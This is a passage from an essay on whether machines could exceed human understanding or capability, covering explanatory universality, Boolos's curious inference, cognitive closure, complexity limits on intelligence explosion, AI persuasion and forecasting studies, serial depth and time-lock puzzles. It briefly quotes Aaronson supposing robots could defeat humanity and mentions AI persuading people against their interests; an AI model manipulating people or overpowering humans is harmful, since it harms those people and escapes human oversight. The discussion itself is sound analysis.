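He could have answered more simply that inherited differences in the speed or memory of brains could explain the twin findings without affecting what anyone can eventually understand. Computers differ greatly in speed and memory but can still perform the same range of computations. This answer would require him to give up Hall's conclusion, but not universality.

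Critics on LessWrong have also asked at what IQ universality begins. If it begins at a particular score, a defender should be able to say why people ten points lower lack it. If it comes in degrees, the smartest people may have more of it than others, and something else could have more than they do. A defender can reply that there may be a sharp threshold that nearly all healthy people exceed, and that differences in IQ among them reflect only how quickly and willingly they learn. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test. Some adults never learn to use decimals despite years of school. If defenders attribute every such case to a lack of interest or the wrong culture, no observation of a healthy person could count against universality.

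### No proof of a universal learner

The word "universal" sounds authoritative partly because of Turing's work. But he proved only that universal computers are possible, and there is no comparable proof for learning or explaining. A proof would first require definitions of "explanation" and "understand" as precise as Turing's definition of his machine, and nobody has provided them. Deutsch sometimes acknowledges this. He calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and says he only tentatively assumes that the various abilities of persons arrive together.

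Neuroscientists also call the brain a universal learner, but in a more modest sense. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the hypothesis that most of the brain's abilities come from one general method of learning, rather than from many separate parts that evolved for separate jobs. Such a method could still fail on some things.

For one precise kind of learning, a universal learner is provably impossible, because no program can learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer could generate. Given any program that reads the digits so far and always predicts the next one, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer could generate this sequence, yet the program gets every digit wrong. A second program could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers, but the same method produces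 another sequence that defeats the second program. Learning to predict therefore differs from computing, where one machine can imitate all the others.

This doesn't refute Deutsch. The rule behind the troublesome sequence takes one sentence to state, so anyone can understand it once it is explained, even if they couldn't discover it from examples. But we can't assume that learning is universal just because computing is.

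Griffiths argues that human limits shape how people learn. People have little time and one brain each, and they cannot copy what they know directly into another brain. They need to learn from few examples, so they rely on strong built-in expectations about what the right answer will look like, and they divide problems into smaller goals. Machines can have far more data and can copy what they learn, so they may not need these habits. Griffiths concludes that machine intelligence may work differently from ours, which is a weaker claim than that it could have ideas we can't grasp.

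### Boolos's curious inference

There is an example from logic in which a change of concepts, and not a faster computer, makes an impossible task easy. The logician George Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, presented an argument with five premises and one conclusion. It uses a starting object, which we can think of as the number 1, a way to get from any number to the next, a function f of two numbers, and a property D. The premises are:

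1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If any number has D, so does the next.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

We can prove this one number at a time, since 1 has D, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on up to f(5, 5). But f(5, 5) is so large that this would take too many steps. Each row of the following table grows much faster than the one above, because the third premise uses the results of one row as the inputs to the row before.

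| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos means 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of four twos is 65,536. A tower of five has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

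A proof doesn't have to count up one at a time, but in first-order logic the alternatives don't help much. First-order logic is the standard system for making statements about all objects, such as all numbers, but not about all collections of objects. As the logician Jeffrey Ketland explains, Boolos found that even the shortest proof in the first-order system he considered has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Nobody could write that proof down, because it has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

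Second-order logic also allows statements about all collections. It includes a *comprehension principle*, according to which any condition that one can state picks out a collection, namely the things that meet the condition. In this system a proof takes a page or two. One version goes like this:

1. Call a collection *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number it contains, also contains the next. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection. N is itself inductive.
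2. By the fourth and fifth premises, the things with property D form an inductive collection. So everything in N has D, and it is enough to show that f(5, 5) is in N.
3. If x is in N, so is f(1, x). This holds for x = 1, because f(1, 1) is 2. Each time x goes up by one, the result goes up by two, which never leads out of N. So the values of x for which it holds form an inductive collection, and this must include all of N.
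4. Now suppose that for some n, f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the same is true for n + 1. It holds for x = 1, because f(n + 1, 1) is 2. If f(n + 1, x) is some number m in N, then by the third premise f(n + 1, x + 1) equals f(n, m), and by our supposition that is in N too.
5. So the claim is true for n = 1 and passes from each n to the next, which makes it true for every n in N. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5), and therefore it has D.

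The second-order proof never computes f(5, 5). It also hardly changes if we replace 5 by a larger number, whereas the first-order proof grows without bound, as *A Lost Proof* points out. Ketland's *Boolos Curious Inference* splits the second-order argument into fourteen small lemmas, and a computer program quickly checked each one. Automatic provers can now find nearly all of the proof themselves once someone gives them the right definitions.

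### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Boolos's example illustrates a general result that Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 about a series of formal systems for arithmetic. The first system covers only numbers, the next also covers collections of numbers, the one after that adds collections of collections, and so on. A computer could follow many rules for turning a length into a longer one, such as doubling it, squaring it, or building a tower of twos of that height. Ketland explains that, for any such rule, two neighbouring systems can both prove infinitely many statements whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the length the rule produces from the length of their shortest proof in the stronger one.

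In general, therefore, no computable amount of extra time makes up for a missing concept. A clerk who uses only the weaker system can in principle find the long proof by going through all possible proofs in order. In practice he will never finish, while someone with better concepts may need only an afternoon. This badly weakens the idea that computational universality leaves only unimportant differences between minds, because two minds that can in principle prove exactly the same statements may still differ enormously in which ones they ever prove.

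But a human, Boolos, found the short proof, and it rests on a centuries-old idea, that whatever is true of 1 and passes from each number to the next is true of all numbers. Most people who read the premises as statements about numbers can see that the conclusion follows, much as they can see that a row of dominoes will fall without watching every one. Deutsch could fairly count this as a success for his view, because he thinks universal explainers can invent new concepts in just this way.

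Gödel's theorem also partly supports both sides. The series has no last system, so there will always be statements that are much easier to prove in a further system. But people already know how to get from each system to the next. The theorem leaves open whether important scientific problems have short solutions in concepts that people would never think of, and whether people could learn those concepts from a machine that had thought of them. The second question matters more for explanatory universality.

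### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think there are truths that people could never grasp. Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* for this in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to theories about electrons, even though electrons exist.

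McGinn argued that the human mind cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain produces conscious experience. Introspection can't identify this property because it shows us only our experiences, not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain from outside shows us only physical things in space, and theories that explain those things will only add concepts of the same sort. Neither method reveals the link between brain and experience. McGinn did not think the link was magical, and he thought a different kind of mind might find it ordinary.

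Noam Chomsky had earlier distinguished *problems*, which people can hope to solve, from *mysteries*, which are beyond our cognitive abilities. He regarded the mind as a biological organ like any other. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime. Chomsky thought that the built-in structure that lets children learn a language so quickly must also prevent us from understanding other things, since a structure that favours some ideas has to disfavour others.

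Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails because monkeys are not puzzled by electrons and cannot even understand the question, while we do understand the questions about consciousness and free will. He also used Chomsky's own theory against him, arguing that if people can in principle understand any of the infinitely many sentences in their language, they should be able to read a book that sets out the best possible answer in short, clear sentences.

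Dennett's argument about books seems too quick, because someone can follow every sentence of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. His point about questions is stronger, but it covers only the questions people have thought to ask. If there are truths we cannot grasp, as monkeys cannot grasp electrons, we should not expect to be puzzled by them.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry drew a more useful distinction in "Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure" (2017). People are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they can't grasp it intuitively, and *cognitively* closed if they can't reach or represent it at all. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but physicists discovered it and use its equations to make correct predictions. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mostly that no answer about consciousness feels satisfying, which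 would show psychological closure at most.

This affects what we should mean by superhuman understanding. If grasping an idea means having an intuitive feel for it, people already fail to grasp some of their own discoveries, and a machine that could picture four dimensions would have superhuman understanding. The standard is much higher if grasping an idea means being able to state it, test it and use it on new problems. A machine would then have to grasp an idea that people could not, and nobody has shown that such an idea exists.

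Yampolskiy argues that there must be ideas humans cannot understand. One argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. This is true if full understanding means representing every state, but we understand the air in a room quite well without representing every molecule. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores show how people compare with one another, not which concepts they can understand. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a score that about one person in 10^23 would reach.

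Deutsch's charge that closure amounts to belief in the supernatural also fails. No chimpanzee will ever grasp quantum theory, yet quantum theory is not supernatural, so something could be beyond human understanding and still be part of nature. But Deutsch can fairly say that closure is a poor explanation of any particular failure. Someone who declared heredity a permanent mystery in 1850 would have been wrong, and nothing available at the time would have distinguished it from a mystery that really was permanent.

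There is some reason to think that very different minds would share some basic ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described trying to explore all possible Turing machines, beginning with the simplest. There were soon far too many to go through, but he concluded that certain ideas, such as those of arithmetic, are likely to turn up in any mind that develops by searching through possible processes, and that this might let us communicate with aliens about arithmetic. There is less reason to expect different minds to share ideas that take a long search to find, since they might reach them by different routes or not at all.

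### Which sense of "superhuman" universality settles

Computational universality comes close to ruling out machines that are superhuman in principle, since the idealised clerk can compute anything an ordinary digital computer can. Quantum computers hardly change this, because Deutsch proved that they can compute the same things and differ only in speed.

The view that human reasoning is already universal does almost nothing to rule out machines that are superhuman in practice, and neither Deutsch nor Egan claims otherwise. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and accepts that people couldn't solve some versions of it in the age of the universe, though the difficulty of such problems may also limit machines. In Egan's example, the aliens wait while we fill the notebook, and he exempts anything that has to happen in real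 time, which includes most of war, business and politics.

Whether superhuman understanding is possible depends entirely on explanatory universality, which is a reasonable conjecture with a good record but no proof. Deutsch's appeal to brain implants doesn't support the conjecture, because an idea that somebody can grasp only after surgery is one that teaching could not convey. If a machine used an idea successfully on new problems, and able people who studied the idea for years could not learn to do the same, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch. The closest thing to such a test so far is the attempt to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than they do.

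## The view that hard problems limit what more intelligence can do

A mind with far better methods than ours might still achieve only a little more than we do, if the problems that matter get harder so quickly that each increase in ability achieves less than the last. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued this in 2014 in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", using chemistry as an example. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, when chemists began to simulate molecules, yet simulation was still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, doubling the size of a molecule quadruples the work.

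Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, applied a similar argument to jobs. Some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he concluded that people who work on them "need never fear for lack of work". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, made a more limited claim in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, partly because even exponential gains in computing are not enough to solve some problems, and no computer can solve certain others at all.

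### An AI twice as smart as its makers

Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The arithmetic seems to be as follows. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI does twice as much design work in the same time. Under a square law, twice the work gets only √2 (about 1.41) times as far, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.

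But the team had already reached an intelligence of 2, so with twice the work the AI should reach √2 times that, or about 2.83, which is 141% of its own intelligence. The 70% figure also can't be right because, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, an AI could produce a mind as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

The corrected calculation still gives Naam something. If every machine designs its successor in the same way, the successor's intelligence is twice the square root of the designer's. The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never passes 4. However, this ceiling depends on several assumptions:

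- Doubling a mind's intelligence exactly doubles the design work it can do.
- Each generation has the same amount of time and the same computers as the last.
- Each generation starts again from nothing instead of building on earlier work.
- The square law itself is true, for which Naam offered only the analogy with chemistry.

The third assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the work accumulates, so that reaching an intelligence of N takes N² units of work in total. A machine that is twice as intelligent then works twice as fast, but each further small improvement also takes twice as much work. The two effects cancel, so intelligence grows at a constant rate. If the total is N³ instead, growth slows over time but still has no ceiling.

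The square law therefore implies that each doubling takes longer than the one before, not that progress stops. Davidson, quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, says that if the returns to software research exceed a certain threshold, doublings come faster and faster even on fixed hardware, and otherwise they come more and more slowly. Naam's more recent argument, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), also relies on measurements rather than chemistry. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, although progress has sped up.

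These arguments concern how fast machines improve, and even slow or limited improvement could take them well past us. Under assumptions that favour Naam, the limit is four times the combined intelligence of a large research team, which would still be superhuman in practice.

### What a millionfold gain in computing buys

The effect of more computing depends on how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The table shows what someone could do with a million times as much computing and the same method.

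| How the cost grows | Gain in size | If 100 was the limit before |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | 1,000,000 times larger | 100 million |
| As the square of the size | 1,000 times larger | 100,000 |
| As the cube of the size | 100 times larger | 10,000 |
| Doubles with each extra variable | about 20 more variables | about 120 |

Only the last row fits the claim that a far better mind would solve only slightly larger problems. Naam's example uses a square law, and in that row a millionfold gain makes a great difference. He also suggested that the difficulty of raising intelligence might grow exponentially, which would put it in the last row, but his only evidence was that many other problems behave that way.

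The last row also holds only if nobody finds a better method. If someone found one whose running time doubled only with every second variable, the limit on the old computer would rise from 100 variables to 200, a much larger gain than the old method would get from a million times more computing. So exponential problems, which benefit least from faster computers, can benefit most from a better method if one exists.

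### Chaotic systems

Some problems stay hard however intelligent the solver is, because the necessary information is missing. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate allows about ten more doublings before the forecast becomes useless, which extends its range by about 20 days. Making them a million times more accurate extends it by about 40 days. The range of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

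Real weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest features of the atmosphere grow much faster than errors in the large ones, which would limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks however good the instruments became. A more intelligent forecaster can't get past this limit, because two atmospheres that look identical to every instrument can have different weather a month later.

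This seems to me the most solid limit that anyone has proposed, but it only limits detailed prediction. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. People can also steer systems that they can't predict. A child can keep a bicycle upright for miles with small corrections, though without a rider it would soon fall in a direction that is hard to predict. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann about the weather: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." So far, nobody has learned to control the weather.

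### The argument premise by premise

Gwern reconstructs the argument from complexity roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to very hard classes of problem.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than everybody else.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
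5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will have only small long-term effects.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, as with a completed sudoku. The "very hard classes" include the *NP-hard* problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and therefore that no quick method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

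The first premise sounds plausible because many important tasks are NP-hard, but Gwern objects that NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, and only if we demand a perfect answer every time. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a planner who can compare every possible route through 20 cities could manage only 24 with a million times as much computing. But people have used other methods to find the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

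A similar example from logic is the standard task of finding out whether any setting of a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a set of conditions. The number of possible settings doubles with each added variable, yet a planning program completed a test with 1.12 million variables and 108 million conditions. The program could do this because real-life problems usually have a lot of structure, which lets a program rule out huge numbers of settings at once.

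Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that complexity theory is largely about worst cases and that AI mostly relies on rules of thumb, but he says there are limits to how good these rules can be. One such limit applies to conditions that each involve three different variables. Setting every variable by tossing a coin satisfies seven-eighths of such conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, even when some setting satisfies all of them. But this result is again about guarantees, and on most practical problems programs do much better than coin tosses.

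Some problems are hard even in typical cases, and cryptographers work to find them. If a code has no weakness, each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can easily stay ahead of an attacker with any realistic amount of computing. Gwern argues that attackers rarely need to solve the mathematical problem. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, America's National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and exploited faulty software. A smarter attacker might find more ways to avoid the mathematical problem. But such ways don't always exist, and a correctly encrypted and safely stored message may stay secret however intelligent the attacker is.

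The third premise leaves out constant factors, such as how fast a particular machine or program runs. Complexity theory excludes these by design and describes only how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger. Two agents can therefore face the same growth while one is a million times faster. Gwern thinks this is enough to refute the premise, but judging by the table, this seems true only when the computation grows as a power of the problem's size. For a truly exponential problem, being a million times faster lets an agent handle only 20 more variables.

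The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, argues that if P and NP differ, this limits every ordinary computer and probably the human brain as well, so it doesn't show how the two compare. He says robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. Myhrvold's argument also fails to compare computers with people, since a problem that will always be hard for computers may be even harder for mathematicians. Myhrvold mentions chess and Go as impressive successes of AI, although both are also extremely hard by the standards of complexity theory. Naam now expects machines to become superhuman in formal mathematics, and cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

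Small advantages can also bring large rewards, contrary to the fourth premise. A runner who is 1% faster wins the race, and a shipping company that saves 1 or 2% on its routes gains a lot if its profits are only a few per cent of its revenue. In other cases the reward depends on passing a threshold. A spy who can test 2^60 keys can read messages that a spy who can test 2^40 cannot, even though the difference is only 20 bits of key length.

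Small advantages often build up over time. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 with Komodo, a chess program rated 3,358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected 94% of the points in each game. If we treat this as its chance of winning and ignore draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Advantages also multiply when success is the product of several factors, so an agent that is 10% better at each of ten stages of a project would do about 2.6 times as well overall. But advantages don't build up everywhere, because rivals may copy a good method within weeks, or a project may spend most of its time waiting for experiments. The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule but true of some kinds of work.

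The seventh premise is the weakest, because people can copy machines. William Hertling, in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), agrees with Naam that an AI won't improve itself beyond recognition within weeks. But he supposes that the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 100 computers ten years later and one computer ten years after that. By then there could be a civilisation of such minds, or one mind running 10,000 times faster, without any progress on NP-hard problems.

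Yampolskiy (2017) replied directly to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, though he had earlier made most of the same arguments himself, including that better answers to some problems will come only from more hardware. He notes that a machine doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, which is clearly right. Walsh had also given an example of diminishing returns in which each improvement is half as large as the last, so the total gain never exceeds a fixed limit. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is true, but that series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20, so it does little to support predictions of rapid growth.

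He also suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits that complexity theory describes, which is probably too optimistic. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method takes about the square root of the usual number of steps. If the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables, a quantum computer could handle about twice as many variables in the same number of steps, but the growth would still be exponential.

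A narrower version of Naam and Myhrvold's argument survives. If a problem is exponentially hard in typical cases, can't be approximated well and can't be avoided, the first three premises hold, and a better mind may do little better than we do. Breaking codes that are still unbroken and making detailed long-range weather forecasts are probably problems of this kind. We can't use complexity theory to determine whether the same is true of science, business or politics, because nobody has shown that success in them depends on solving the hardest cases of any problem.

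### Is there room above trained people?

Other sceptics argue from how well people already perform. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human limits matter as much as they do in chess in few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, they think, trained people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own interests.

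In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

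They gave the humans a good chance. Some were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The top prize was £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, when they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

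| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | Further points gained by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best of the 275 people had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's average. The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

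The second experiment also suggests where the advantage came from. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about 51 words at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The AI was superhuman in practice mainly because it could supply more information in the same conversation. Under those limits, it argued about as well as very good humans, which is roughly what a believer in a ceiling on skill would expect.

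These results count heavily against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion by text. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about people acting against their own interests. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did involve real money, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar earlier tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. A more relevant test would compare how often an AI and a skilled con man can talk people into handing over their passwords.

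Forecasting is closer to what they predicted, and the evidence there is more favourable to them. Wilson and Bash, who work for the forecasting website Metaculus, describe a tournament in early 2025 in which 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 100 of those questions for comparison and did much better than the bots. In another Metaculus tournament a year later, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, the professionals won again, but the gap had nearly closed.

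Other comparisons give similar results. ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, still ranks the median superforecaster first, but LightningRod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that several AI systems now trail by a statistically insignificant margin. LightningRod sells one of those systems, and the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post from July 2026, estimated that the best AIs score about 31 and the top professionals 36, and predicted that the AIs would catch up within about six months.

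*AI forecasting in 2026* gives good reasons to doubt some researchers' claims that AI had already caught up with human forecasters. The claims come from tests on questions whose answers were already known, so information about the outcomes may have leaked to the model. One model's error was about 2% lower than a human crowd's on 177 questions, but only after the researchers made an adjustment to the model's probabilities that they didn't make to the crowd's. Without the adjustment, its error was about 5% higher.

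The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of leaked answers because people and AIs forecast events that haven't happened yet. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, each season's contest has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In 2025 an AI came eighth out of 549 contestants, and in 2026 there were reports that an AI had won a Cup. A win would be impressive, but with so few questions and so many contestants, whoever comes first probably needs luck as well as skill.

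If AIs match professional forecasters but don't surpass them, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting. We would expect the rapid progress of the past year whether AIs are approaching a ceiling at human level or are about to surpass humans.

A small difference in forecasting scores may also hide an important advantage. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. On the error scale that the Good Judgment Project used, a perfect forecaster who says 70% has an expected error of 0.42, because the outcome is still partly chance. Someone who says 60% has an expected error of 0.44. It would take many questions to detect this difference, but a gambler who knows that the chance is 70% and can bet at odds that imply 60% makes an average profit of about 17% per bet.

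## Which problems need many steps in sequence

When computer scientists call a problem easy or hard, they usually mean the total number of steps it takes, not its serial depth, which is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Depth matters more for comparing machines with people, because a team often can't make up for doing fewer steps in sequence. So the claim that machines could use procedures that no number of brains could run depends largely on whether important problems need great depth.

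### Circuits with width and depth

Theorists study depth by describing a computation as a circuit, a loop-free network of simple gates. Each gate takes 0s and 1s from the input or from earlier gates and produces a single 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The number of gates is the total work. The depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and the width is the number of gates at one level, all of which can operate at the same time. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a solution to a problem consists of one circuit for every input length and a simple program that generates the circuits.

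A circuit of unlimited width could solve any problem in a few levels by storing the answer for every possible input and looking up the right one. But an input of just 300 binary digits has about 10^90 possible values, far too many for any real circuit to store. Theorists therefore let the number of gates grow only as a fixed power of the input's length, n, and ask how little depth is enough.

| Class | Depth allowed | Examples |
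|---|---|---|
| TC0 | The same number of levels for every input length | Multiplying two long numbers, sorting a list |
| NC | A fixed power of log n | Finding out whether two places in a network are connected |
| P | A fixed power of n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Gates in TC0 circuits can have any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that allowing majority gates does not change NC as a whole, which is why some writers call the same class TC. For an input of a million digits, log n is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log n)² has about 400 levels.

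Problems in NC can look sequential. Suppose a treasure hunt has a thousand boxes, each containing the number of the next box. One person has to open them one after another. But a thousand helpers can each stand at a box and ask the helper at the next box where that one leads, so that every helper learns the box two places ahead. In the second round, each asks the helper at that box and learns the box four places ahead. The distance doubles every round, so they find the treasure within ten rounds.

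This works because a thousand boxes are few enough for the helpers to prepare for every place the hunt might reach. A computation with just 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible intermediate states, too many for any team to prepare for.

The *P-complete* problems seem to be the hardest problems in P to speed up this way. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and there is a simple way to translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on a given input. Working through the gates in order solves it. Every computation in P has an equivalent circuit, so a general method for flattening deep circuits would flatten everything in P.

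Most theorists believe that no such method exists and therefore that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. So a fixed number of levels could still turn out to be enough for every problem that computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps.

### Rule 110

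Even a system as simple as Rule 110 can give rise to a P-complete problem. It consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), which all update at once in each round. A white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour. A black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. If the first row has a single black cell, the pattern grows to the left: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001 and so on.

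Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable first row. His construction was too slow to show that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved this in 2006 with a faster one.

Suppose we want the colour of one cell after 1,000 rounds. It depends on three cells in the row before, five cells in the row before that, and so on, which adds up to exactly a million updates. A worker who does one update a second needs about 12 days. With 1,999 workers, each needed cell in a row can have its own worker, and the job takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

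Adding even more workers can help a little. A cell's colour ten rounds from now depends on 21 cells today, so a huge team could make a table of all two million patterns of 21 cells and then jump ten rows at a time. That would cut the job to about 110 rounds, including ten to make the table. But jumping 20 rows at a time would require a table with 2.2 trillion entries. Some starting rows are also easy, such as an all-white row that stays white.

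*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far in saying that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". P-completeness implies only that, if NC is smaller than P, no reasonably sized team of processors can reduce the number of rounds to a fixed power of log n for every starting row.

### One fast worker and many slow ones

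One worker who is 100 times as fast can always imitate 100 slow workers by doing one step for each of them in turn, if there is enough memory for all their intermediate results. The 100 slow workers can match the fast one only while there are enough steps that can be done at the same time. If a round contains w updates and there are p workers, the round takes at most w/p + 1 seconds. The whole job therefore takes at most W/p + D seconds, where W is the total number of updates and D is the depth, and at least the larger of W/p and D.

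For the prediction of Rule 110, without tables, W is a million and D is 1,000.

| Number of workers, or speed of one worker | Time for that many ordinary workers | Time for one worker that much faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 to 11,000 seconds | 10,000 seconds |
| 1,999 | 1,000 seconds | about 500 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 seconds | 1 second |

The two are nearly equal at first, and then the extra workers have nothing to do.

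### The time-lock puzzle

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner relied on this difference in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), where they wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They needed a computation that people couldn't split among many computers, because someone with a thousand computers can search for the key to an ordinary code a thousand times faster. In his slides *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), Rivest illustrates the idea by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

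The puzzle works like this:

1. The maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get n, and publishes n together with a number t.
2. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same with the result, t times in all.
3. The last remainder unlocks the message.

With n = 77 and t = 10, the numbers run 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. The maker, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, doesn't have to do all ten squarings. Together they raise 2 to the power of 2^10, or 1,024. By Euler's theorem, only the exponent's remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16.

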